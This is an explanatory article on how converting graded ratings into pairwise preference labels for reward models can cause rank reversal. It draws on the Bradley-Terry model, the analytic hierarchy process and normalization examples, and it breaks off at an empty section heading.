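# Rank reversal when graded ratings are converted into pairwise preferences for reward models

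## Graded ratings, pairwise matrices and reward models

A reward model is a neural network that rates the quality of a response to a prompt with a single number. Developers use reward models to train language models and to pick the best of several outputs. Most reward models learn from pairs of responses in which one is labeled "better" and the other "worse". Some of those labels come from a person or a language model that compared the two responses side by side. In other cases, someone rated each response on its own, say from 1 to 5, and a script compared the two ratings to produce the label.

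Decision analysts have used pairwise judgments of this sort since the 1970s, especially in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the mathematician Thomas Saaty's method for choosing among options on several criteria. In 1983, Belton and Gear published the first example of rank reversal, in which AHP swaps the order of two options although nobody has changed their mind about either. The question is whether this can also happen when ratings are converted into training pairs for a reward model.

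### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a rater gives graded ratings, from 1 to 5, to three responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", judging each on its own. Response A explains the scattering of sunlight correctly but in dense prose and gets a 4, B mentions scattering without explaining it and gets a 2, and C wrongly attributes the color to reflection from the sea and gets a 1. Comparing the ratings yields three preference labels: A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C. For each pair, the training file holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the ratings. Ratings of 5, 4 and 1 would therefore produce the same training data.

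To learn from those lines, a reward model needs a rule that links scores to wins. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out as follows. Each response $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ may be any real number, turns this into

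$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written $\sigma$ below, of $i$'s score minus $j$'s. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a 2-point lead for $i$ gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to all of them does not change it. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not show that the first response is better.

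Training adjusts the network so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. For one pair, with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ to the prompt $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. Suppose that the network currently scores A, B and C at 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. The gaps are 0.5 for A over B, 1.5 for A over C and 1.0 for B over C, and the losses come to 0.47, 0.20 and 0.31, an average of 0.33. A network that scored all three alike would have an average loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69.

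The loss on a correctly ordered pair shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so with these three labels alone, it would keep falling as the gaps grew without limit. In a real reward model, the gaps depend on labels that contradict each other, similar responses to other prompts, and when training stops (usually after a single pass over the data, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Nothing in the loss pushes the learned gaps towards those between the rater's scores of 4, 2 and 1.

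This is still the standard recipe. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the reward model as a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that reads the prompt and response and outputs a score at the last token. According to the paper, the labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

### Ratios, differences and signs

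Between the ratings and the final scores stands a pairwise matrix, a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ records how far option $i$ is preferred to option $j$. Researchers who ranked films for Netflix data went through the same steps before reward models for language models existed. Gleich and Lim (2011), in *Rank Aggregation via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, turned star ratings into pairwise comparisons, fitted one score per film to the comparisons, and sorted the films by score. They and Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, give several ways to fill the matrix, which start from the ratio of two ratings, their difference, or merely the sign of the difference. For the ratings 4, 2 and 1, with rows and columns in the order A, B, C, these are

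$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&4\\ \tfrac12&1&2\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix},\quad D=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&3\\-2&0&1\\-3&-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad S=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top right entry of each matrix compares A with C. It shows that A's rating is four times C's in the ratio matrix ($R$), three points higher in the difference matrix ($D$), and only that it is higher in the sign matrix ($S$). The three preference labels in the training file are the entries above the diagonal of $S$.

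One reason to work with pairs is that rating scales are arbitrary, and a relative measure removes some of that arbitrariness, though how much depends on the matrix. If the scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same ratings would be 3, 1 and 0. $D$ would not change, but in $R$ the lead of A over B would grow from 2 to 3, and the comparisons with C would require division by zero. Doubling every rating leaves $R$ unchanged but doubles the entries of $D$. $S$ is unaffected by either change, or by any other relabelling that keeps the order, but it drops all information about how large the leads are.

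A matrix is consistent when all its entries follow from a single list of scores. For ratios the test is $m_{ik} = m_{ij}\,m_{jk}$ for every three options, and Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, note that a matrix passes it exactly when there are weights $w$ with $m_{ij} = w_i/w_j$. Saaty (2013), in *On the Measurement of Intangibles*, gives the example of someone who prefers spring to summer by 2 and summer to winter by 3, and who should therefore prefer spring to winter by 6. For differences the test is $m_{ik} = m_{ij} + m_{jk}$, and taking logarithms of a ratio matrix turns the first test into the second. $R$ passes because $2 \times 2 = 4$, and $D$ passes because $2 + 1 = 3$, as expected for matrices that both came from one list of ratings. Matrices that a person fills in cell by cell usually fail.

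The preferences in the sign matrix $S$ do not contradict each other, but the matrix is inconsistent because $1 + 1$ is not $1$. Jiang and colleagues show that this is unavoidable for any three options without ties, because the signs around the triangle add up to 1 or 3 in absolute value, never to the 0 that consistency requires. A total of 3 means a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The most one can require of a sign matrix is therefore that it has no cycles. Tran (2011), in *Pairwise Ranking*, calls this weaker property transitivity and calls the property of a consistent matrix "strong transitivity".

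The row averages of $D$ are 5/3, −1/3 and −4/3, which recover the original gaps of 2 points and 1 point. The row averages of $S$ are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, which keep the order but lose the relative sizes of the gaps, putting B exactly halfway between A and C.

### How AHP turns judgments into a ranking

In AHP, people judge ratios directly, without giving ratings first. The user starts by breaking the decision into a hierarchy, with a goal at the top, criteria below it, and the options at the bottom. Saaty's example is a family choosing among three houses on eight criteria, such as size, neighbourhood and financing. For each pair of criteria, the family says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). A 5 for size over transport means that size is strongly more important. Eight criteria make 28 pairs. The family then compares the houses with each other on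 each criterion, which gives eight more matrices of three judgments each.

The next step extracts a list of weights from each matrix. Saaty's own method is the principal eigenvector, the list of positive weights $w$ that solves

$$M w = \lambda_{\max}\, w,$$

where $M$ is the matrix of judgments and $\lambda_{\max}$ its largest eigenvalue. In words: if one multiplies each entry in a row by the weight of the option it refers to and adds up the row, the result is proportional to the weight of the row's own option. For the matrix $R$ the weights 4, 2 and 1 do this, since the three rows add up to 12, 6 and 3, three times the weights. The main rival method takes the geometric mean of each row,

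$$w_i = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{n} m_{ij}\Big)^{1/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of options. For $R$ that gives 2, 1 and ½, the same proportions. Bozóki and Csató record that the two methods agree on every consistent matrix, and on every matrix of three options even when it is inconsistent. From four options upwards they can part.

Suppose a judge filled in $R$ by hand and put A at 3 times C, where consistency would require 4. No list of weights reproduces that matrix exactly. Both methods return compromise weights of about 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, and the largest eigenvalue rises from 3 to 3.009. Saaty measured inconsistency from this rise, using the index $(\lambda_{\max} - n)/(n - 1)$. Dividing the index by its average over random matrices of the same size gives the inconsistency ratio, and as a rule of thumb Saaty accepted ratios below 0.1.

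Finally AHP combines the criteria. Each matrix fixes its weights only up to a common multiple, so the weights need a shared unit before anyone can add them across criteria. The usual choice is to make them sum to 1 within each criterion. The total for option $i$ is then

$$V_i = \sum_{c} v_c\, w_i^{(c)},$$

with $v_c$ the weight of criterion $c$ and $w_i^{(c)}$ the weight of option $i$ on that criterion. Applied to the three responses about the sky, let $R$ hold the judgments on accuracy, and let the judgments on clarity put A, B and C in the proportions 1 : 3 : 2. Accuracy counts for 0.6 and clarity for 0.4. The normalized weights are 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143 for accuracy and 0.167, 0.5 and 0.333 for clarity. A totals 0.41, B 0.37 and C 0.22, so A wins despite its dense prose.

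The scores depend on the unit chosen for the weights. In Saaty's house example, houses A, B and C score 0.345, 0.369 and 0.285 when the weights on each criterion sum to 1. Dividing by the largest weight on each criterion instead gives 0.315, 0.383 and 0.302. House B ranks first both times, but Saaty notes that the two procedures can produce different rankings.

### The two causes of rank reversal

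A rank reversal is a change in the order of two options even though the judgments about those two have not changed. In *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Mazurek and Calvo (2025) sort the known cases into two groups by what did change.

In one group of rank reversals, two options swap order when another option is added or removed. The added option may be a poor one or a near copy of an existing one (a clone). These reversals violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement in decision theory that the order of two options should not depend on which others are available. Normalization is a common cause, because a divisor such as the sum over all options changes whenever an option is added or removed.

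In the other group, the options and judgments stay fixed while the method or numerical scale changes. Bozóki and Csató reproduce a matrix of five options with an inconsistency ratio of 0.082, which is within Saaty's limit. The eigenvector ranks the second option highest, with 38.96 per cent of the weight against 36.57 for the first option. If each question changes from "how much better is $i$ than $j$?" to "how much worse is $j$ than $i$?", every answer stays the same, and the result is converted back, the first option leads by 40.64 per cent to 36.42. A change of scale can also reverse a ranking. Mazurek and Calvo give a case in which the eigenvector order of two options flips when "more important" counts as 6 instead of 2.

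In principle, two methods can derive completely different rankings from the same matrix. Tran compared the eigenvector, the row geometric mean and the tropical eigenvector, and proved that for any two of these methods and any two orders of four or more items, there is a matrix from which one method produces the first order and the other produces the second. Such matrices may be rare, however. In a simulation of 2,500 mildly inconsistent matrices that Bozóki and Csató review, the rankings differed only slightly between methods, and only options with close weights swapped places. They also show a later counterexample in which the two leading options swap despite a clear gap between their weights.

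Both causes plausibly have counterparts in preference data, but this is an inference, since the AHP results concern other calculations. The set of options changes when a developer samples a fourth response to the prompt or drops one. The method changes when a developer averages the same ratings differently or treats a one-point gap as a tie. Using a divisor that does not depend on the set removes the reversals caused by a divisor that changes with the set, but it does not help a developer choose between two methods that disagree about a fixed set of judgments.

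### Magnitudes and wins

AHP and reward modelling are formally similar: the Bradley-Terry odds that $i$ beats $j$ are $p_i/p_j$, the same form as the entry $w_i/w_j$ of a consistent AHP matrix. Jiang and colleagues list both approaches as ways to build a pairwise matrix, taking ratios of scores from multi-criteria decision theory and the log-odds of winning from the Bradley-Terry model.

AHP computes its weights from a full matrix in which a judge has stated the size of every preference. A standard reward model is trained only on which of two responses won, often for just a few of the possible pairs, so it has to infer the sizes from how often one kind of response beats another. If 80 of 100 raters choose A over B and the model fits that pair exactly, the odds are 4 to 1 and the score gap is $\log 4$, about 1.39. One AHP judge who declares A four times as good as B produces the same ratio.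 But the raters' ratio measures how much they agree, not how strongly they prefer A, so all 80 may have found A barely better.

A rank reversal that depends on stated magnitudes or on the eigenvector does not necessarily reappear in a reward model. A reward model is still at risk of rank reversal without an eigenvector, because it reduces many labels to one score per response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the score learned from many evaluators reflects the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function, and is not a neutral "human preference".

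There are three views on how converting ratings into pairs affects rankings. The first is that the conversion is harmless, because labels computed from one list of ratings can only repeat the order of that list. The second is that normalization reverses rankings. When developers rescale ratings of several qualities, or from several raters, by a quantity that depends on the other responses present, adding a third response can change the order of two others before any label exists. The third is that the reversal occurs in the reward model itself, which merges conflicting labels into one score. The model can then rank responses roughly by their average win rate, which depends on the other responses each one was compared with.

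## The view that the conversion is harmless

Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, point out that any list of ratings can be converted into pairwise comparisons, and that people with the same preferences can still give very different ratings. If so, the conversion keeps the preferences and removes differences in how people use the rating scale. A proof supports the view that the conversion is harmless when all the ratings come from a single rater.

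### One rater, one order

Suppose one rater gives positive ratings $s_1, \dots, s_n$ to $n$ responses, and a script fills a ratio matrix with $m_{ij} = s_i/s_j$. For any three responses,

$$m_{ij}\,m_{jk} = \frac{s_i}{s_j}\cdot\frac{s_j}{s_k} = \frac{s_i}{s_k} = m_{ik},$$

so the matrix is consistent whatever the ratings were. With differences, the middle rating cancels in the same way: $(s_i - s_j) + (s_j - s_k) = s_i - s_k$.

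The weighting methods then have nothing to disagree about. For the eigenvector method, weighting the entries of row $i$ by the ratings and adding them up gives

$$\sum_{j} \frac{s_i}{s_j}\, s_j = n\,s_i,$$

which makes the list of ratings an eigenvector with eigenvalue $n$. It is the principal one, because a positive matrix has only one positive eigenvector, up to a common multiple. The geometric mean of row $i$ is $s_i$ divided by the geometric mean of all the ratings, and in the difference matrix the row average is $s_i$ minus the mean rating. Each method therefore returns the rater's order. *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) gives the general reason: a consistent matrix has rank 1, meaning that its columns are all multiples of one list. *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (2019) adds a third method, based on column sums, which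 gives the same result. Bozóki and Csató treat this agreement as a minimum requirement, known as correctness, for any reasonable weighting method.

The sign matrix is not consistent, but its row totals still preserve the rater's order. If $s_i > s_k$, then row $i$ is at least as large as row $k$ in every column and strictly larger in column $k$, where it has a 1 and row $k$ has a 0, so its total is larger. The Bradley-Terry loss also leads to the rater's order if the network can fit the labels. A pair that the network ties or puts in the wrong order has a loss of at least $\log 2$, about 0.69, so once the losses on all pairs add up to less than that, every pair is in the right order. For the three responses about the sky, that means an average loss below 0.23 per pair.

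Adding a fourth response gives the matrix another row and column, but the entry for A against B still depends only on the ratings of A and B.

### Rescaling one rater's scores

Rescaling the ratings before comparing them leaves every label unchanged if the rescaling function $g$ is strictly increasing, because then $g(s_i) > g(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i > s_j$. The usual choices meet this condition. A z-score subtracts the rater's mean and divides by the rater's standard deviation, min-max scaling subtracts the lowest rating and divides by the range, and a relabelled scale might replace 1 to 5 with 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. The exception is a rater who gave every response the same rating, for whom z-scores and min-max scaling would divide by zero.

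The result holds even for set-dependent normalization. If a rater gives responses A, B and C ratings of 4, 2 and 1, their z-scores are 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07. If the same rater gives a fourth response a 5, the mean rises from 2.33 to 3 and the standard deviation from 1.25 to 1.58. The z-scores of A, B and C become 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The gap between A and B shrinks from 1.60 to 1.26, but A stays ahead because z-scoring applies the same increasing function to both ratings each time.

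A function that never decreases but is flat in places can remove preference labels by creating ties, but it cannot reverse them. For example, if a developer collapses the scale into "poor" (1 to 3) and "good" (4 and 5), B and C tie and their label disappears, while A still beats both.

The proof requires the same $g$ on both sides of the comparison. It therefore stops in two cases:

- The label compares scores from two different raters. Each rater has a personal scale, so $g_1(s_i) > g_2(s_j)$ does not show that either of them would put $i$ above $j$. The same problem arises if a developer standardizes one rater's scores separately in two batches and then compares across the batches.
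- The label compares averages over raters or aspects. Rescaling the terms of an average can change which average is higher.

Averages still form one list of scores, so the matrix computed from them is consistent and the labels contain no cycles. But rescaling the ratings differently before averaging may produce a different ranking, and no one could tell from the resulting pairs.

### What the pairs remove

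Converting within one rater also has a positive benefit, since it removes that rater's leniency. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a model of leniency that the Swiss National Science Foundation, among others, uses for grant reviews. The score that reviewer $r$ gives to proposal $i$ is

$$y_{ri} = \theta_i + b_r + \varepsilon_{ri},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the true quality, $b_r$ the reviewer's leniency and $\varepsilon_{ri}$ random error. In the difference between two scores from the same reviewer, $b_r$ cancels. Between two reviewers, $b_r - b_s$ remains and can outweigh the difference in quality.

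The paper's simulations use standard deviations of 2 for quality, 1 for leniency and 0.5 for error. Under the model, these values make a label comparing two random proposals wrong about 8 per cent of the time if one reviewer scores both, and about 16 per cent of the time if a different reviewer scores each. Real leniency can be considerable. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that the machine learning conference NeurIPS asked its reviewers in 2016 to give a 3 or better to the top 30 per cent of papers, and nearly 60 per cent of reviews gave such a score.

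Removing leniency helps only if the raters have such a bias. In the simulations in *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025), reviewers' rankings improved the estimates of paper quality when reviewers had additive biases like $b_r$, but averaging the raw scores was the most accurate method when reviewers were unbiased.

Some advantages of pairs exist only when people make the comparisons directly. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each task, direct comparisons were faster and contained fewer errors than pairs computed from ratings. A follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), derives how much less noisy comparisons must be than ratings to give better estimates. A developer who converts existing ratings gets neither advantage, because the pairs keep the ratings' noise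 and the slower task has already been done.

### Whether the order is enough

The conversion discards the size of each lead. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model does not need it. If a developer uses the model to pick the best of several responses, any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same one. Their requirement for a learned reward $\hat r$ and a true reward $r$ is that, for any two prompt-response pairs,

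$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

The true reward is unobserved, so they define order consistency as the probability $\Pr[\hat H = h]$ that the model's order $\hat H$ agrees with the annotator's label $h$. They assume the annotator is right with probability $\xi(\Delta r)$, which rises from at least one half towards 1 as the gap in true reward $\Delta r$ grows.

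Their proposition links the two kinds of agreement. Suppose the model agrees with the labels with probability at least $1 - \delta\epsilon$, where $\epsilon < 3/20$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the gaps, the model's agreement with the true order at a given gap is at least

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\xi^2 + \epsilon\,(1-\xi)^2.$$

With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the model must match 99 per cent of the labels. The guarantee is then about 81 per cent at gaps where the annotator is right 95 per cent of the time.

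That premise is demanding because no model can match fresh labels more often than the labels match the truth, so 99 per cent agreement requires labels that are almost never wrong. A simpler argument works with worse labels. A model can misorder a pair only if the label is wrong or the model disagrees with the label. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong and the model disagrees with 15 per cent, it orders at least 75 per cent of pairs correctly. Converting one rater's scores into preferences does not increase either percentage.

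The experiments covered more than 12,000 setups with six language models. Existing reward models scored the responses in place of human annotators. Sun and colleagues turned these scores into labels with a controlled share of errors, which were more frequent where the scores were close. They then trained new reward models on the labels and used each one to pick the best of 500 responses. They compared Bradley-Terry models with ordinary classifiers trained to predict whether each response, taken separately, was a winner or a loser. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as label errors rose from 5 to 38 per cent, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong.

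So a method that does not model the size of preferences can compete with the standard one. But all the methods learned from pairs, so the experiments do not measure what a developer loses by discarding the scores. Picking the best of 500 is also the use most favorable to the argument, because it depends only on order.

Training a language model by reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the language model is likely to produce. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance of those scores to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. In a simplified setting, they also prove that a reward model that ranks every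 pair correctly can be arbitrarily slower to learn from than one that gets almost every pair wrong. So the claim that only the order matters is too strong for reinforcement learning, although slow training is a different problem from a reversed ranking.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always find the preferred model from preference labels alone, because the labels don't record which prompts matter more. Suppose one language model is better on a medical question and another is better on a question about style. Two developers may agree on the better response to each question but disagree on which question matters more. They would produce identical labels but want different models, so any algorithm that uses only the labels must choose the wrong model for one of them.

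To measure importance, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay for the better response. A model trained on those amounts produced the preferred response on 51.6 per cent of held-out examples, against 51.1 per cent for a standard method that used only the labels. Weighting the examples by the amounts widened the gap, to 56.7 per cent against 52.8. The labels mainly lacked information about which examples mattered most. Keeping ratings from 1 to 5 would not necessarily supply it, since, as the paper notes, a 5 on such a scale does not mean five times as good as a 1.

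### What ratings reveal beyond order

The main objection to converting is that it throws away information. By the data processing inequality, no estimate based on processed data can beat the best estimate from the original data. Shah and colleagues show that the inequality does not imply that asking people for ratings is better than asking them for comparisons, because people do not compare items by rating each one and then subtracting. The inequality does apply to a script that converts ratings, because the script subtracts one rating from another.

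The information that pairs discard can be useful even when nobody knows how each rater uses the scale, as Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. A defender of pairs could otherwise argue that not knowing this makes the information worthless. Wang and Shah assume that each item has a true value $x_i$ and that reviewer $j$ reports $f_j(x_i)$, where $f_j$ is strictly increasing but otherwise arbitrary, and may even be chosen by an adversary. In the simplest case, two reviewers each rate one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has compared the two items, so a method that uses only within-reviewer order has to guess which has the higher value and is right half the time.

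Always choosing the item with the higher score is no safer. If one reviewer's scores are all above the other's, the rule picks whichever item the lenient reviewer happened to get. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule beats guessing in every case. Their randomized rule does. It picks the higher-scored item with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)}{2},$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two scores and $w$ is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to but not including 1, such as $w(t) = t/(1+t)$.

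Suppose a strict rater would give A a 3 and B a 1, and a lenient rater would give them 5 and 4. If the strict rater gets A, the scores are 3 for A and 4 for B, and the rule picks A with probability 0.25. If the lenient rater gets A, the scores are 5 and 1, and the probability is 0.9. Each assignment is equally likely, so the rule is right 57.5 per cent of the time. It works in general because A's possible leads add up to

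$$\big(f_1(x_A) - f_1(x_B)\big) + \big(f_2(x_A) - f_2(x_B)\big),$$

which is positive whenever A is truly better. A's lead when it is ahead is therefore larger than its deficit when it is behind, if it is ever behind, and the rule puts more trust in larger leads. Raters with a five-point scale sometimes give ties, which breaks the assumption of strictly increasing functions, but the sum is still positive if at least one of the two would rate A above B.

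The result extends to more than two items when each reviewer scores one randomly chosen pair, the pairs do not cover all possible comparisons, and every true ranking is equally likely. An estimator that uses the scores then has a strictly higher chance of recovering the whole ranking than any estimator that uses only the reviewers' orders, whatever the true values and scales.

Wang and Shah's theorem refutes the claim that ratings contain nothing useful beyond order, but does not show that the conversion reverses anything. Their estimator starts from a ranking consistent with every reviewer's own order. It uses the scores only to order neighbouring items when the comparisons don't determine their order, so it never reverses a label based on one reviewer's two scores. The theorem also does not support the usual alternative of averaging ratings across reviewers. Wang and Shah prove that when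 each reviewer sees only one of two items, neither the mean nor the median score is guaranteed to do better than random guessing, however many reviewers there are.

The gain can also be small. In a simulation with two reviewers, one of whom added a full point to values between 0 and 1, the best version of the rule made about 9 per cent fewer errors than guessing (roughly 45 in 100 instead of 50). Wang and Shah limit their argument to careful work such as peer review, because hurried crowdworkers may give scores that contradict their own rankings.

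*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* instead defends rankings because they take less of reviewers' time. It estimates that a reviewer needs about an hour to sort ten short summaries and about 15 minutes to score one. At those rates, reviewers could include each paper in twenty sorts in the time they would need to give each one eight scores. A developer who has not yet collected any judgments can use this argument. One who already has the ratings can keep them alongside the pairs with almost no extra effort, and would need them to compare responses that no single rater has seen together.

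## The view that normalization reverses rankings

A label computed from one rater's overall scores matches that rater's order, however the developer rescales the scores. But some rating schemes ask raters to score aspects such as accuracy and clarity separately, and a script combines the scores. If the script first rescales each aspect's scores by a quantity that depends on all the responses in the set, adding a third response can reverse the order of two others.

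### A copy that changes the winner

*Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) gives a version of Belton and Gear's 1983 example that uses scores from 1 to 10 instead of the original's pairwise judgments. The scores could be aspect ratings of three responses to the prompt "How do vaccines work?", with depth, concision and accuracy counting equally. Response A is short and gets 1 for depth, 9 for concision and 8 for accuracy. B is thorough but long and gets 9, 1 and 9. C is rambling, shallow and wrong and gets 1 on everything.

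The script divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings on that aspect, as AHP usually does with its weights, and averages the results. The sums are 11, 11 and 18, so

$$V_A=\tfrac13\Big(\tfrac{1}{11}+\tfrac{9}{11}+\tfrac{8}{18}\Big)\approx 0.45,\qquad V_B=\tfrac13\Big(\tfrac{9}{11}+\tfrac{1}{11}+\tfrac{9}{18}\Big)\approx 0.47,$$

and C gets 0.08. B wins. Now suppose that the language model happens to generate B a second time, and call the copy D. Nobody changes a rating, but the sums rise to 20, 12 and 27:

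$$V_A=\tfrac13\Big(\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{9}{12}+\tfrac{8}{27}\Big)\approx 0.37,\qquad V_B=\tfrac13\Big(\tfrac{9}{20}+\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac{9}{27}\Big)\approx 0.29.$$

D also gets 0.29 and C gets 0.06, so A now wins. The label for A against B flips, and the training file gains a new label in which A beats the copy. The raw totals stay at 18 for A and 19 for B, so a script that added up the ratings would have ranked B above A both times.

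The gap between the two scores shows where the reversal comes from:

$$V_A - V_B=\sum_c v_c\,\frac{a_c-b_c}{S_c},$$

where $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the ratings of A and B on aspect $c$, $v_c$ is the aspect's weight and $S_c$ is the sum of its ratings. D changes only the sums. At first, A's 8-point lead in concision and B's 8-point lead in depth cancel out, because the script divides both by 11, and B's 1-point lead in accuracy decides. D adds 9 to the sum for depth but only 1 to the sum for concision. A's lead in concision is then worth 8/12, or 0.67, and B's two leads are worth 8/20 + 1/27, or 0.44. In effect, a point of depth has fallen from the same value as a point of concision to 0.6 of it. A copy of A would have had the opposite effect and widened B's lead, to 0.38 against 0.28.

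The reversal does not require an exact copy of B. In *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) recount that Harker and Vargas objected to counting the same option twice, and that the decision theorist James Dyer replied with a near copy. If D gets 8, 1 and 8, it is no better than B on any aspect, but adding it still moves A ahead of B, by 0.37 to 0.30. Peng and colleagues answer that AHP's judgment scale has no step for 9 against 8, and that rounding this comparison to a tie makes A and B equal at the start, so D only breaks a tie. But two of their three ways of adjusting the numbers still produce the reversal, and their argument does not carry over to a rating scale that has both an 8 and a 9.

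An added option can change the ranking even if it resembles neither of the others. In *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, Schoner (1991) starts with two tied options. On two equally weighted criteria, A has values of 1 and 3, and B has values of 3 and 1. Adding a third option with values of 2 and 1, which is clearly worse than B, puts A ahead of B by 23/60 to 21/60.

Normalization can reverse a pair only when each response is better on some aspect, such as a thorough answer and a short one. If one response is at least as good on every aspect and better on at least one, every term in the gap favors that response or is zero, so no positive divisors can change the winner. Schoner also shows that the ratio of two options' scores stays the same if all the divisors change in the same proportion.

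Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, argues that researchers should ignore Belton and Gear's example because weights derived from human judgments are uncertain. A careful judge whose true weights are 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15 but who must round every ratio to AHP's scale gets 0.29, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.14. These weights are wrong even though the resulting matrix is perfectly consistent. This concern is fair for B's initial lead, which is small enough to be an error. It does not explain the reversal, because both calculations use the same ratings, including any errors.

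Ishizaka and Siraj also describe a reversal that normalization does not cause. In a single matrix of five options with an inconsistency ratio of 0.07, option *a* outranks *b* by 0.341 to 0.313. After they delete option *e*, *b* leads by 0.421 to 0.344. This happens because the sizes of the judge's preferences are inconsistent with each other. Ratio and difference matrices computed from ratings are always consistent, so they cannot produce this kind of reversal.

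### Dividing by the maximum

Belton and Gear proposed dividing the values on each criterion by the largest value instead of the sum. AHP users now call this the ideal mode and division by the sum the distributive mode. In the vaccine example, the largest rating on every aspect is 9 with or without D, so A stays at 0.67 and B at 0.70.

In the ideal mode, adding an option cannot reverse the ranking of existing options unless it sets a new maximum, so adding a copy is always safe. Saaty and Vargas therefore used an option with the highest value on one criterion when they looked for a counterexample in 1984. A smaller example needs only two equally weighted aspects. Let A have ratings of 3 and 9, and B ratings of 4 and 7. The maxima are 4 and 9, so A scores (0.75 + 1)/2, or 0.875, and B scores (1 + 0.778)/2, or 0.889. Now add C with ratings of 9 and 1. The maximum on the first aspect rises to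 9, which lowers A's score to 0.67 and B's to 0.61, so A now ranks first and C comes last with 0.56.

Other common ways of rescaling have the same weakness. Suppose a rater scores responses on two aspects from 1 to 5, giving A ratings of 5 and 3, B ratings of 4 and 5, and C ratings of 4 and 2. Min-max scaling within each aspect gives A a total of 1.33 and B a total of 1, so A leads. Adding a fourth response, D, with ratings of 1 and 2, widens the range of the first aspect from 1 point to 4 and shrinks A's advantage over B there from 1 to 0.25. B now leads by 1.75 to 1.33, even though D is no better than any other response on either aspect. Z-scores computed within each aspect also put A ahead before D is added and B ahead afterwards. Division by the sum or the maximum puts B ahead both times, as do the raw totals of 8 for A and 9 for B.

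Changing the divisor does not always change the order. *PEJWAK* (2026), which introduces a method for combining criteria, includes a test in which the researchers delete one option at a time. Every deletion changed at least one normalization bound, but five produced no reversal.

In *Rank, Normalization and Idealization in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty (2003) accepts that the ideal mode can fail and proposes fixing the divisors once, based on the initial options. In Saaty's example, A is three times as good as B on efficiency, and B is twice as good as A on cost. With equal weights, A leads by 0.75 to 0.67. Option C is then added, which is twice as good as A on efficiency but only a quarter as good on cost. If the user recalculates the divisors, B leads with 0.58, followed by C with 0.56 and A with 0.50. If the user keeps the original divisors, A and B retain their scores, and C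 wins with 1.06 because its efficiency value is allowed to exceed 1.

Freezing the divisors prevents later reversals but makes the result depend on which options were present at the start. If Saaty's user had started with all three options, B would have stayed ahead of A permanently. A developer who froze divisors separately for each prompt would have the same problem, because the first batch of responses would determine how much each aspect counts.

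Graded ratings allow a simpler solution because their scale is set before any response is rated. A developer can divide every rating by 5, or subtract 1 and divide by 4, whatever ratings the responses receive. *PEJWAK* contains a proof that its scores do not depend on the set of options when the user fixes the weights, the bounds and the direction of each criterion in advance. This holds for a weighted sum with constant divisors because the formula for the gap between two responses contains no term that depends on a third.

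### What the weights refer to

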